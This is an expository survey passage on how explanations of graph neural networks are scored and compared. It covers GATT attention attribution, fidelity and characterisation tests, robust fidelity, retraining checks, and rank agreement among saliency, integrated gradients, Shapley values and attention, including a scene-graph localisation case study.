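Attention did poorly in a 2020 benchmark by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, who cautioned that they had tried only one way of turning weights into scores. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the conversion method was the problem. Their method, GATT, scores edges using the computation tree, which has the target node at its root and branches out one layer at a time to every node that sends it information. The same edge can appear several times in the tree.

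GATT finds each appearance of an edge, multiplies its attention weight by all the weights on the way from there to the target, and adds up the results. For the edge from u to s and the target t, this gives

score = Σ P_m(t, s) · α_su(m), summed over the layers m.

Here α_su(m) is the edge's weight in layer m, and P_m(t, s) is the path product from s to t over the later layers. In the last layer, P is 1 if s is the target and 0 otherwise.

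In Shin and colleagues' example, an edge from node 40 to the target, node 27, has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer message reaches the target directly and counts in full. The first-layer message must then pass through the target's self-loop, which has a weight of 0.25, so the score is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. Averaging the two edge weights would give 0.575, mostly from the 0.9, even though the self-loop reduces that message's weight by three quarters.

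To test the scores, Shin and colleagues took 100 target nodes per dataset and weakened one edge at a time by setting its raw score to zero before the softmax. They then measured the correlation between the edge's score and the drop in the predicted class's probability. The results for two-layer models were:

| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, plain average | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
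| Cora | 0.847 | 0.176 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| CiteSeer | 0.852 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| PubMed | 0.881 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.013 |

GATT's improvement over averaging is very large for GAT. For GATv2, GATT is still better than averaging, but its correlations are close to zero. The test may be partly responsible, because setting an edge's raw score to zero does not make its weight zero, since exp(0) = 1, and it strengthens the edge if the raw score was negative. GATT did well for GATv2 too when measured by how well an edge's score predicts that weakening the edge will flip the predicted class, with an AUROC of 0.962 on Cora against 0.623 for the plain average.

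Adding a third layer to the GATs lowered the plain average's correlation on all three datasets, for example from 0.176 to 0.097 on Cora, while GATT stayed at about 0.85 or above. Both parts of the method contribute. On three-layer GATs for Cora, removing the path weights lowered GATT's correlation from 0.862 to 0.639, and averaging an edge's appearances instead of adding them up lowered it to 0.690. On PubMed, the path weights mattered much more than the adding. Removing them lowered the correlation from 0.849 to 0.420, while averaging lowered it to 0.830.

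Shin and colleagues also compared edge scores with known answers on two synthetic tasks, using three-layer models. Unlike the correlations, this comparison measures plausibility. In the infection task, where the answer is the path from an infected node to the target, GATT had an AUROC of 0.998 for GAT and 0.863 for GATv2, compared with 0.879 and 0.472 for the plain average. In BA-Shapes, where the answer is a house-shaped motif attached to a random graph, GATT and saliency both reached about 0.96 for both models, compared with about 0.79 for the plain average.

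GATT tends to favour edges near the target, even within a house motif. This makes sense for edges, because information from distant nodes also has to cross the last edge, but it makes less sense when we turn the edge scores into node scores. In the path t – u – w, crediting the sender gives 0.8 for t, 0.8 for u and 0.4 for w, although w has the highest path product. This happens because u also gets credit for its second-layer message, much of which came from w. The plain path product is better for scoring input nodes.

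GATT also does not fix the problem with values. In a one-layer model its scores are the attention weights, so it would still rank the nodes in the three-node head in the order a, b, c.

### When high-attention nodes do matter

Despite these problems, several recent studies found that the nodes with the most attention had more influence than average. In *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, removing the image region with the highest outgoing attention lowered the model's confidence about five times as much as removing a random region. Keeping only the top three regions gave an F1 of 73.8%, against 36.9% for the bottom three. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for learned neighbour weights in a non-GAT model. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest weight had 12.2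 times the effect of removing one at random, and removing the top ten had 3.0 times the effect. *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini, 2025) ranked attention second only to IG on scene graphs, which represent rooms and the objects in them.

However, doing better than random removal is a weak test. The three-node head passes it, since deleting a changes the output by 1.05 while deleting a random node changes it by 0.52 on average, but attention still ranks b and c in the wrong order.

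Training can make attention weights more faithful explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) added a penalty for spreading attention over many neighbours. With this penalty, attention gave the most faithful explanations of the three explainers tested. Without it, GNNExplainer, which learns which edges to keep, did best. The deletion formula suggests why the penalty helps. When a few neighbours get nearly all the weight, removing the others changes little unless their values are extreme, because their weights are close to zero. But the penalty has to be part of training, so the model being explained is not the one we would otherwise have used.

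## Testing scores by removing and keeping nodes

If a node's score is high, removing the node should change the output. This makes it possible to test scores without a list of relevant nodes, and the same procedure works for all four explainers:

1. Rank the nodes by score.
2. Fix a budget, such as the top three nodes or the top 10%.
3. Remove the top nodes, run the model again and record how far the output falls.
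4. Go back to the original graph, keep only the top nodes and record how far the output falls.
5. Repeat for many graphs and average each of the two results.

As with Shapley sampling, "removing" can mean changing a node's features or deleting the node with its links.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the characterisation score

Steps 3 and 4 produce two numbers:

fidelity+ = output for the full graph − output without the top nodes

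fidelity− = output for the full graph − output for the top nodes alone

A high fidelity+ means that the top nodes are necessary for the output, and a fidelity− near zero means that they are sufficient for it. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combine the two in a weighted harmonic mean, the characterisation score:

score = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊/fidelity+ + w₋/(1 − fidelity−))

The weights w₊ and w₋ sum to one and are usually equal. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two terms. If fidelity+ is 0.9 and 1 − fidelity− is 0.1, the score with equal weights is 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two terms is 0.5.

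The output can be the probability of a class or whether the predicted class stays the same. If the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.99 to 0.55 in a two-class model, fidelity+ is 0.44 when measured by probability and 0 when measured by class, because the predicted class stays the same. *GraphFramEx* measures by class and allows a comparison with either the predicted class or the true one. The predicted class is the right choice for testing faithfulness, because the explanation should account for what the model did even when it was wrong.

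For the capped sum of 1, 1 and 0.5 in the toy model, the results with equal weights are:

| Top nodes | Output without them | Output with only them | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Node a is enough to produce the full output, but its characterisation score is 0, the same as c's, because a is not necessary. When we remove a, node b still brings the sum to the cap, and the output falls only when we remove both. IG and Shapley values rank a and b above c, which is the best ranking here, but a test with a budget of one node would score it no higher than a ranking that put c first.

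A score of 0 can also have the opposite cause. In the model x₁x₂ with both features at 1, removing either input or keeping only one brings the output to 0, so each input is necessary but neither is sufficient. Fidelity+ and fidelity− are therefore worth reporting separately, and for several budgets.

In the last row of the table, selecting the whole graph gives a perfect score without showing which nodes matter, so every explainer needs the same budget. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the nodes within the budget, so two explainers that select the same set score the same.

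Negative contributions also cause confusion. In the three-node attention head, deleting node a raises the output from 0.7 to 1.75, so fidelity+ is −1.05. This counts as a failure if the test uses signed changes, but as a success if it uses absolute changes. Signed changes suit explainers that rank nodes by how much they support the prediction. Saliency and attention weights have no sign, so absolute changes are a fairer test of them.

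### Early results from GraphFramEx

Amara and colleagues applied the test to GNNs that classify nodes. They compared twelve methods on synthetic graphs, ten real datasets and a graph of eBay transactions. The methods included saliency, IG and three that don't use the model: random scores, distance from the target node, and PageRank, which measures how easily a random walk from the target reaches each part of the graph. Each explanation could contain at most ten edges, so they had to convert the node scores from saliency and IG to edge scores.

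On the real datasets, saliency had the highest characterisation score overall and was also the fastest. It did particularly well on necessity. Only saliency, distance and occlusion (which removes one edge at a time) had a fidelity+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings tested, so IG never reached that level. Most methods did well on sufficiency, possibly because removing edges leaves the target's own features in place, and those features are sometimes enough to predict its class. The result for distance is a reason to be cautious about necessity scores too, since edges close to the target can matter a great deal whatever the model has learned.

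The ranking was different on the eBay graph, where the task was to explain why the model had flagged a transaction as fraudulent. GNNExplainer was by far the best method there. Amara and colleagues suggest it did better because it scores edges and features separately, while saliency and IG derive their edge scores from the features.

A faithful explanation can be very different from a plausible one. In a later benchmark, *PowerGraph*, Varbella, Amara and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict whether an outage in a power grid would spread and leave demand unmet. Saliency and IG had the highest fidelity+ on three of the four grids, yet the edges they selected included none of the power lines that failed in the simulated cascade. The model could evidently make its prediction without those lines. On the largest grid, however, every explainer had a fidelity+ near zero and there were only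 11 cases to explain, so the ranking there is weak evidence of which method is better.

### Saliency against random edges

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, kept the explainer fixed and varied the model. They tested saliency on eight models and eight node-classification datasets. Their test scores edges, not nodes: each edge's score is the sum of the gradient norms at its two ends. They masked the top 10% of edges within two steps of the target, computed the characterisation score from the change in probability, and subtracted the score for the same number of random edges. For three standard GNNs, the differences, multiplied by 100, included:

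| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | WikiCS | Elec-Computers | Elec-Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.6 | 5.4 | 23.7 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| GAT | 11.3 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 30.2 | 12.0 | 51.8 | 25.7 | 24.8 |

Saliency did better than random for every model on every dataset, but its advantage varied widely. Averaged over all eight datasets, the advantage was 31.3 for GFT (a model pretrained on many graphs), 27.2 for GraphSAGE and 24.3 for GIT (also pretrained). It was 14 or less for each of the other five models, including GCN and GAT. For GCN on CiteSeer, the advantage was 5.4 with a standard deviation of 5.7 over five training runs, so it is uncertain.

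Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models give reliable edge saliency, but their results could also have another explanation. If a model relies mostly on the target's own features, removing edges has little effect, so fidelity+ is near zero for both salient and random edges. The difference between them is then small even if saliency has ranked the edges correctly.

A large difference can mislead as well. The score of every edge attached to the target includes the target's own gradient, which pushes those edges up the ranking. Some of saliency's advantage over random edges may therefore come from favoring edges close to the target. Comparing saliency with a baseline that ranks edges by distance from the target, as in *GraphFramEx*, would show how much.

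### Gradient times input against saliency

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers on two-layer GCNs and GATs, in tasks that predict a class or a number for a node or an edge. They changed the input one step at a time, starting with the highest-scoring part, and checked at each step whether the output had fallen further than with a random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the output had fallen further. It should be about 0.5 for random scores, although ties count as failures and can lower it.

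For edges, each step removed one edge. For features, each step replaced a value with one from a real example for which the model predicted something else, which avoids inputs full of zeros. The average pertinence was:

| Task | Features: saliency | Features: gradient times input | Features: IG | Edges: saliency | Edges: gradient times input | Edges: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
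| Node regression | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge classification | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Edge regression | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Gradient times input was about as good as IG and much better than saliency. It was also faster than IG, taking 0.02 seconds per explanation in edge classification compared with 0.73. In node classification, changing about 25 features chosen using gradient times input or IG altered the predicted class, compared with about 50 chosen using saliency.

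The gap on features fits the earlier point that a bare gradient can be large for a feature the node doesn't have. The gap on edges probably has a different cause. An intact edge normally has a weight of 1, so multiplying its gradient by the input doesn't change it. The only difference between the two scores is then that saliency discards the sign, which gradient times input keeps. Saliency therefore ranks edges that oppose the prediction near the top, and removing those edges strengthens the prediction.

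These results reverse the order of saliency and IG found in *GraphFramEx*. The two benchmarks differ in datasets, budgets and the way they derive edge scores, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal. Nerini and colleagues rank features and edges instead of whole nodes, and their comparison includes neither Shapley sampling nor attention weights. Their results are good evidence for multiplying the gradient by the input, but they bear only indirectly on node rankings.

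### Graphs unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that a graph with nodes removed may be unlike anything the model was trained on. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for a positive label is a nitro group, NO₂, which has only two bonds. A network trained on whole molecules has never processed such a fragment. It may have relied on the nitro group in the full molecule even if it gives the fragment alone a low probability of being mutagenic.

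*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) gives evidence that this happens in practice. It found that, in a network's internal representations, fragments explaining why a molecule was toxic were closer to non-toxic molecules. The paper also ran the keep-only test on scores of known quality. Random scores did best on one synthetic dataset. On graphs made from handwritten digits, the best result came from reversing the correct scores so that the irrelevant edges ranked highest.

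How serious this is depends on what we want to know. If we want to describe the model as a function, including its behaviour on odd inputs, we can use its outputs for strange fragments. Shapley values average over many such outputs by definition. But if we want to know what information the model used for a particular molecule, a fall in the output caused by the strangeness of the fragment is misleading.

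### Removing only a few edges at a time

One remedy is to change the graph less. Zheng and colleagues propose robust fidelity, whose removal test removes each selected edge with a probability of 0.1 instead of removing them all. Its sufficiency test keeps all the selected edges and keeps each remaining edge with a probability of 0.9. Both tests average over 50 random draws. Smaller changes keep the graph closer to the training data but make the test less informative.

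To check the measure, Zheng and colleagues took the known motif in each graph and spoiled it by degrees, dropping some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones. The worse the explanation, the lower fidelity+ should be. The rank correlation between fidelity+ and the number of wrong edges should therefore be −1:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary fidelity+ | Robust fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
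| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust fidelity ranked the explanations in almost exactly the right order in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both measures completely reversed the order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network had generalised poorly. But the check assumes that the model uses the motif. If the GIN had learned something else, the motif would be the wrong standard, and its low fidelity could be correct.

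Robust fidelity also has more trouble with redundancy. When two nodes can replace each other, removing a few nodes at a time rarely shows that either matters. Suppose we select a and b in the toy model and remove the message from each with a probability of 0.1. The output falls by 0.5 if both messages are removed, which happens in 1% of draws, and otherwise doesn't change. The expected fidelity+ is therefore 0.005, compared with 0.5 when we remove both for certain. In the model x₁x₂, losing either input reduces the output to zero, so fidelity+ falls only from 1 to 0.19.

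In a follow-up, *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) acknowledge two other weaknesses. Some models are unreliable even after small changes, and a tenth of a large explanation can still be a lot to remove. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, and never remove more in the test than they did in the fine-tuning. The same copy can be used for all explainers. They tested this method on images, time series and text, but not on graphs. It ranked deliberately degraded explainers more accurately than earlier measures did.

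### Retraining after removal

A more thorough remedy is to train the model on the reduced graphs. *GInX-Eval* removes the top 10% of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls even after fine-tuning, the removed edges contained information that the model could not get elsewhere.

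On a synthetic dataset with house and grid motifs, this worked as intended. Without fine-tuning, even removing the irrelevant edges first lowered accuracy. With fine-tuning, it no longer did, while removing the motif edges first caused a sharp fall after only 10%.

In tests of a dozen explainers on six datasets, removing the edges chosen by IG generally harmed the model's predictions less than removing random edges. The gradient methods and occlusion had the lowest scores of all on every dataset except one made up of molecules containing benzene. Amara and colleagues conclude that these methods should not be used to generate explanations.

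That conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. On every dataset except the benzene one, random removal did about as much damage as removing the correct edges. A test that barely separates correct scores from random ones is not a good basis for rejecting an explainer. Many edges in these graphs also seem redundant, since the fine-tuned model still had an accuracy of 85% on MUTAG after half the edges were removed at random.

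The other reason is that retraining measures whether the remaining graph still contains enough information to predict the label, not whether the original model used what we removed. If we removed the charged nitrogen that the ADRB2 model relied on and retrained, the new model might learn to use the benzene ring and the carbon chain instead and predict just as well. IG would then get a low score even though it had correctly identified what the original model used.

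The removal itself can also reveal the class. If an explainer removes a ring from molecules of one class and a chain from molecules of the other, the retrained model can learn to recognise the gaps, so accuracy stays high however important the removed atoms were. *F-Fidelity* avoids this by choosing at random what to remove during fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned copy is still a different model from the one we set out to explain.

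### When the test matches the explainer

An explainer has an advantage if it removes nodes in the same way as the test when computing its scores. The clearest case is occlusion, which scores a node by how much the output changes without it. If the test removes only one node, in the same way as occlusion, and counts changes in either direction, no other explainer can do better, because occlusion's top-ranked node is the one whose removal changes the output most.

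The three-node attention head shows how much this can matter. We can delete the top node and recompute the attention weights, or we can keep the weights and set the node's value to zero:

| Ranking | Top node | Change if we delete it | Change if we zero its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | a | 1.05 | 0 |
| Weight times value | c | −0.37 | −0.4 |

In absolute terms, attention performs best on the first test and weight times value performs best on the second. Both results are correct, and they differ because only deletion shifts node a's weight to the other nodes.

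Gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline have a similar advantage when the test sets features to zero. They give zero-valued features a score of zero, which matches the test result because replacing zero with zero changes nothing. More generally, nodes whose features are far from the replacement value appear more important in a removal test. Shapley sampling has the advantage whenever it removes nodes the same way the test does.

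Even for edges, the method of removal can change the outcome. On five of the six datasets in *GInX-Eval*, the top three explainers or their order changed depending on whether the researchers deleted edges or set their weights to zero. We can reduce the problem by running the test with two removal methods, including at least one that none of the explainers uses. If the explainers rank differently in the two tests, the ranking depends on the removal method.

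### Random scores and random weights

A fidelity of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what random scores would get. The basic control is to draw several random rankings, apply the same budget and subtract their average result. On graphs, the random nodes should also resemble the selected ones in respects other than score. Top-scored nodes often form a cluster near the target, and removing a cluster damages a graph differently from removing scattered random nodes. A stricter control draws random connected groups of the same size, or random nodes at the same distances from the target.

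A second control tests the explainer by replacing the model's learned weights with random ones and recomputing the scores. If the ranking stays nearly the same, it can't reflect much of what the model learned. Saliency in the linear GCN fails this control completely, because its ranking depends only on where the nodes are in the graph. Gradient times input would usually pass, because its ranking also depends on the learned weights.

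Passing this control does not show that scores are faithful, since a ranking can change with the weights and still be wrong. The control is more useful when combined with the removal test, by removing the random network's top-ranked nodes from the graph and measuring the effect on the trained model. In the linear GCN, saliency from either network would get the same fidelity, so any advantage over random nodes would come entirely from position. The same comparison on the models of Guo and colleagues would show how much of saliency's advantage there depends on what the models learned in training.

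## Comparing the four rankings on the same model

Removal tests score each explainer separately, and two explainers can get the same score even if they rank the nodes differently. To see how much the rankings differ, we have to compare them directly on the same model and graph.

### Measuring agreement

We can't compare raw scores across methods because they have different units. IG scores add up to a change in output, attention weights entering a node sum to one, and saliency is a rate of change. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools, and 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. They look at which features rank highest and in what order, usually checking only the top five to ten.

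Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. For n nodes without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a node's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If nodes tie, they share their average rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked nodes that two rankings have in common. Two random rankings of n nodes have an average overlap of k/n, so an overlap of 0.5 is no better than chance if k is half of n. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared nodes by the number of nodes that appear in either list. If two top-three lists share two nodes, the overlap is 2/3 and the Jaccard index is 2/4. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) uses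 the Jaccard index to compare explainers of a language model.

Spearman's correlation between two rankings of a graph's nodes can be high simply because both give a score of zero to the nodes that cannot influence the prediction. Suppose a citation network has 1,000 nodes, and only ten of them, the receptive field, can influence the prediction. Two explainers give the other 990 a score of zero and rank the ten, all with positive scores, in exactly opposite orders. Their correlation is still above 0.999. For node-level predictions, we should therefore compute the correlation only over the receptive field.

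The IG and Shapley rankings also depend on whether we sort nodes by signed score or by magnitude. A node with an IG score of −0.9 may come last by signed score but first by magnitude. Saliency and attention weights have no sign, so it is usually fairer to use magnitude when comparing them with IG or Shapley values.

### Linear models

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, f = b + Σ w_i · x_i, and the baseline is zero. Gradient times input, IG and Shapley values then all give feature i the score w_i · x_i. The gradient is w_i everywhere, so its average along IG's path is also w_i. Adding feature i changes the output by w_i · x_i whichever other features are present, so the Shapley average over orders is that same amount. Ancona and colleagues prove that removing one feature at a time also gives these scores. With a nonzero baseline x′, IG and Shapley values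 both become w_i · (x_i − x′_i), while gradient times input remains w_i · x_i.

Saliency and attention weights don't share this guarantee. The three-node attention head from earlier becomes a linear model if we hold its attention weights fixed and treat the values 0, 1 and 4 as its inputs:

| Explainer | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Saliency | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
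| Gradient times input, IG and Shapley | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The nodes rank a, b, c in the first two rows and c, b, a in the last, so the Spearman correlation between the two orderings is −1. Each score is correct by its own definition, so rankings can disagree completely even on a very simple model without any error in the computation.

The guarantee also depends on how we define a node's absence. If we delete nodes and recompute the attention weights over the rest, the Shapley values become −1.03, 0.06 and 1.68, and node a moves from last place to second by magnitude. Similarly, He, Mishne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that even a GNN that is linear in its features can depend nonlinearly on its edge weights, because it uses the same edge in every layer. If each layer has its own copy of the edge, the GNN is linear in each copy, so the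 gradient for that copy equals the effect of removing it. The two measures were also very similar in a four-layer GNN that they trained on the infection task.

Two methods can rank nodes identically even when their scores differ. If the output is an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as the probability computed from a linear logit, IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline both rank the features by w_i · x_i. Gradient times input gives the same ranking unless the function is flat at that point. This covers a linear GCN with two classes, whichever of the two outputs we explain. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs 5 and 1, for which the IG scores are 180 and 36 and the Shapley values are 170 and 46. IG and Shapley values also rank the nodes identically in the toy model with the cap, although their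 scores differ slightly.

### Why IG can equal the Shapley value

IG and Shapley values also coincide in some models where nodes interact. Give each node v a presence z_v between 0 and 1, and multiply its features by z_v. The output is multilinear if no z_v appears more than once in any term, as in z_a · z_b + 2z_c. IG with a zero baseline then equals the Shapley value.

This follows from a theorem that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it as follows. Let every node other than v be present with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected marginal contribution of v is then

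D_v(t) = Σ t^|S| · (1 − t)^(n−1−|S|) · [ν(S ∪ {v}) − ν(S)], summed over all coalitions S without v.

The Shapley value is the average of D_v(t) as t goes from 0 to 1. Averaging turns the factor in front of the bracket into |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which is the weight in Shapley's formula.

In the toy model, node a contributes only when b is absent, because b alone brings the sum to the cap. With probability (1 − t)², both b and c are absent and a adds 1. With probability t(1 − t), only c is present and a adds 0.5. The average of (1 − t)² + 0.5 · t(1 − t) over t from 0 to 1 is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, as before.

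IG also increases t from 0 to 1, but at each step it evaluates one graph in which every node's features are multiplied by t. Owen's formula averages over graphs in which each node is either fully present or fully absent. At t = 0.5, the scaled features in the toy model add up to 1.25, so IG's gradient is zero, but a's expected contribution under Owen's formula is 0.375. The two methods agree when the output is multilinear, because the expected product of independent on/off variables is the product of their probabilities.

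Heidari and Rabusseau note that only one multilinear function matches the worth of every coalition of nodes. Integrated gradients always gives the Shapley values on that function, so any difference between the two methods on the real model comes from how the model behaves when nodes are only partly switched on.

IG and Shapley values can also agree on outputs that aren't multilinear. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that they agree on products that apply the same function to every input, such as a²b², and on sums of such products. These products are symmetric, so swapping their inputs doesn't change the result. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes the other easy case, a sum of separate functions of each input, however curved. Gradient times input can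 differ from both methods on such sums. For x² at x = 1, IG and Shapley give 1, but gradient times input gives 2.

### The models ab and ab²

The two products used earlier to show the limits of implementation invariance also show where all these methods part. Let a and b both be 1, with a zero baseline. The models ab and ab² have the same output for every combination of zeros and ones:

| Model | Saliency (a, b) | Gradient times input | IG | Shapley |
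|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| ab² | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Only the Shapley values are the same for both models, because they depend only on the on/off outputs. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that, in general, IG with a zero baseline divides a product in proportion to the exponents. In ab¹⁰⁰, IG would give b 100/101 of the total, while Shapley would give it half.

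Sundararajan and Najmi describe how to get from the Shapley value to IG. We divide each input into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. With m = 1 this is the ordinary Shapley value, and b's share of ab² is 1/2. With m = 2 b's share is 7/12, and as m grows it approaches IG's 2/3.

Which answer is better depends on the features. If a and b are one-hot, no real graph has a value between 0 and 1, so b's lead over a comes entirely from inputs that never occur. If the features are continuous, such as distances or charges, the exponent matters because halving a halves the output, while halving b cuts it to a quarter. The equal Shapley values don't reflect this difference.

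The gap between IG and Shapley depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 for both inputs, the formulas in Feng, Zhou and colleagues give 0.29 and 0.58 for IG, and 0.31 and 0.56 for Shapley. The two methods now nearly agree because the Shapley calculation also evaluates the model at b = 0.5, where ab and ab² differ. An average-feature baseline therefore makes Shapley values sensitive to fractional atoms too.

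The smaller of two numbers is another case where they part, and networks with ReLUs can compute it exactly. For inputs of 5 and 1, IG gives the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, because the larger one never limits the result along the path. Shapley gives each input 1/2, because the output is zero unless both are present. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but these don't follow from their own definition.)

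IG and Shapley may differ only modestly in trained networks. Feng, Zhou and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated examples from each of two functions, one without interactions and one with several kinds. Without interactions, the two methods should agree on the true function, and they differed only slightly on the fitted network. With interactions, the differences on the fitted network were not much larger than on the true function. However, these were ordinary networks with five or eight inputs, and a GNN on a molecule has far more possible interactions.

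### Four explainers on one scene graph

Bissessur and colleagues used saliency, integrated gradients, Shapley sampling and attention weights to score nodes in the same trained network, which helps a robot recognise where it is from the objects around it. The network's input is a scene graph that links each place to its neighbours and to the objects visible from it.

The study uses an office scene from uHumans2, a set of synthetic but photorealistic indoor scenes. The office has about 1,300 places and 110 objects: 35 computers, 28 chairs, 15 trash cans, 13 plants, 11 couches and 8 paintings. Each object node stores only its class, not its geometry.

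The network has two ordinary message-passing layers, a GATv2 attention layer with three heads, and a final linear layer that turns each place into 32 numbers. Training made these numbers similar for the same place in the original map and in a copy with some objects moved. The area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC) was about 0.72, compared with about 0.24 for a method that only counts objects of each class. Replacing the attention layer with a third ordinary layer still gave 0.61, so attention helped but was not essential. The attention layer comes after two rounds of message passing, so its weights apply to nodes that already contain information from their neighbours.

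Bissessur and colleagues ranked the classes by deleting all objects of one class at a time, without retraining, and measuring the fall in PR-AUC. For each explainer, they also measured how much the same deletion changed the distribution of node scores. They normalised both measures by the number of objects in the class. A class therefore ranks high for an explainer if removing it shifts the scores a lot, which is not quite the same as its objects having high scores.

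These are the published rankings for three runs, from most to least important, with TC for trash can, CO for couch, PL for plant, PA for painting, CH for chair and CP for computer:

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class removal | TC CO PA PL CH CP | TC CO PL PA CH CP | TC CO PL CH PA CP |
| Saliency | PL TC CH CP CO PA | PL CH CP TC CO PA | PL TC CO CH CP PA |
| IG | TC PL CH CP CO PA | TC PL CH CO CP PA | TC PL CH CO CP PA |
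| Shapley | CO PA TC PL CP CH | CO PA TC CP CH PL | CP CO CH TC PA PL |
| Attention | CO PL TC PA CH CP | CO PL TC PA CH CP | CO PL TC PA CH CP |

The table corrects a misprint in run 2 of the original class-removal ranking, which lists couch both second and last and omits computer. The last entry must be computer, which comes last in the other two runs and has only a minor effect according to the text.

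Bissessur and colleagues also tested necessity and sufficiency, using the change in similarity between a place and its altered copy as the output. In the results they plot, which are from run 1, IG had the highest characterisation score throughout, and attention came second at small budgets but did worse at larger ones. They conclude that IG and attention are the most faithful explainers for this task, partly because these two rankings are closest to class removal. They recommend attention when speed matters, since the network computes it anyway.

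### Checking the verdict

With six classes, the formula for Spearman's correlation simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. For IG in run 1, the largest differences are for couch (second against fifth) and painting (third against sixth). The squared differences add up to 30, so the correlation is 0.14. The same calculation for every explainer and run gives these correlations with class removal:

| Explainer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
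|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| IG | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Shapley | 0.77 | 0.37 | −0.26 | 0.30 |
| Saliency | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

The averages put the explainers in the order the verdict implies, with attention and IG ahead, but the support for IG is much weaker than for attention. In run 1, where IG did best on the fidelity test, its class ranking was almost unrelated to the class removal results. The two results don't confirm each other, but both can be right, because the fidelity test removes individual nodes and measures similarity, while class removal deletes up to 35 objects and measures how well the network finds places.

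The two recommended explainers also disagree with each other. The correlation between IG and attention is 0.09 in run 1 and 0.37 in the other two. IG correlates more strongly with saliency, at 0.94, 0.54 and 0.89 in the three runs. Its correlation with Shapley is negative in every run, at −0.43, −0.43 and −0.31, which is surprising because the two methods coincide in many simple models. One possible cause is sampling noise, since the rankings are based on shifts in the scores and two Shapley estimates from random orders differ even when nothing has changed. This adds noise to every shift for Shapley but not for IG.

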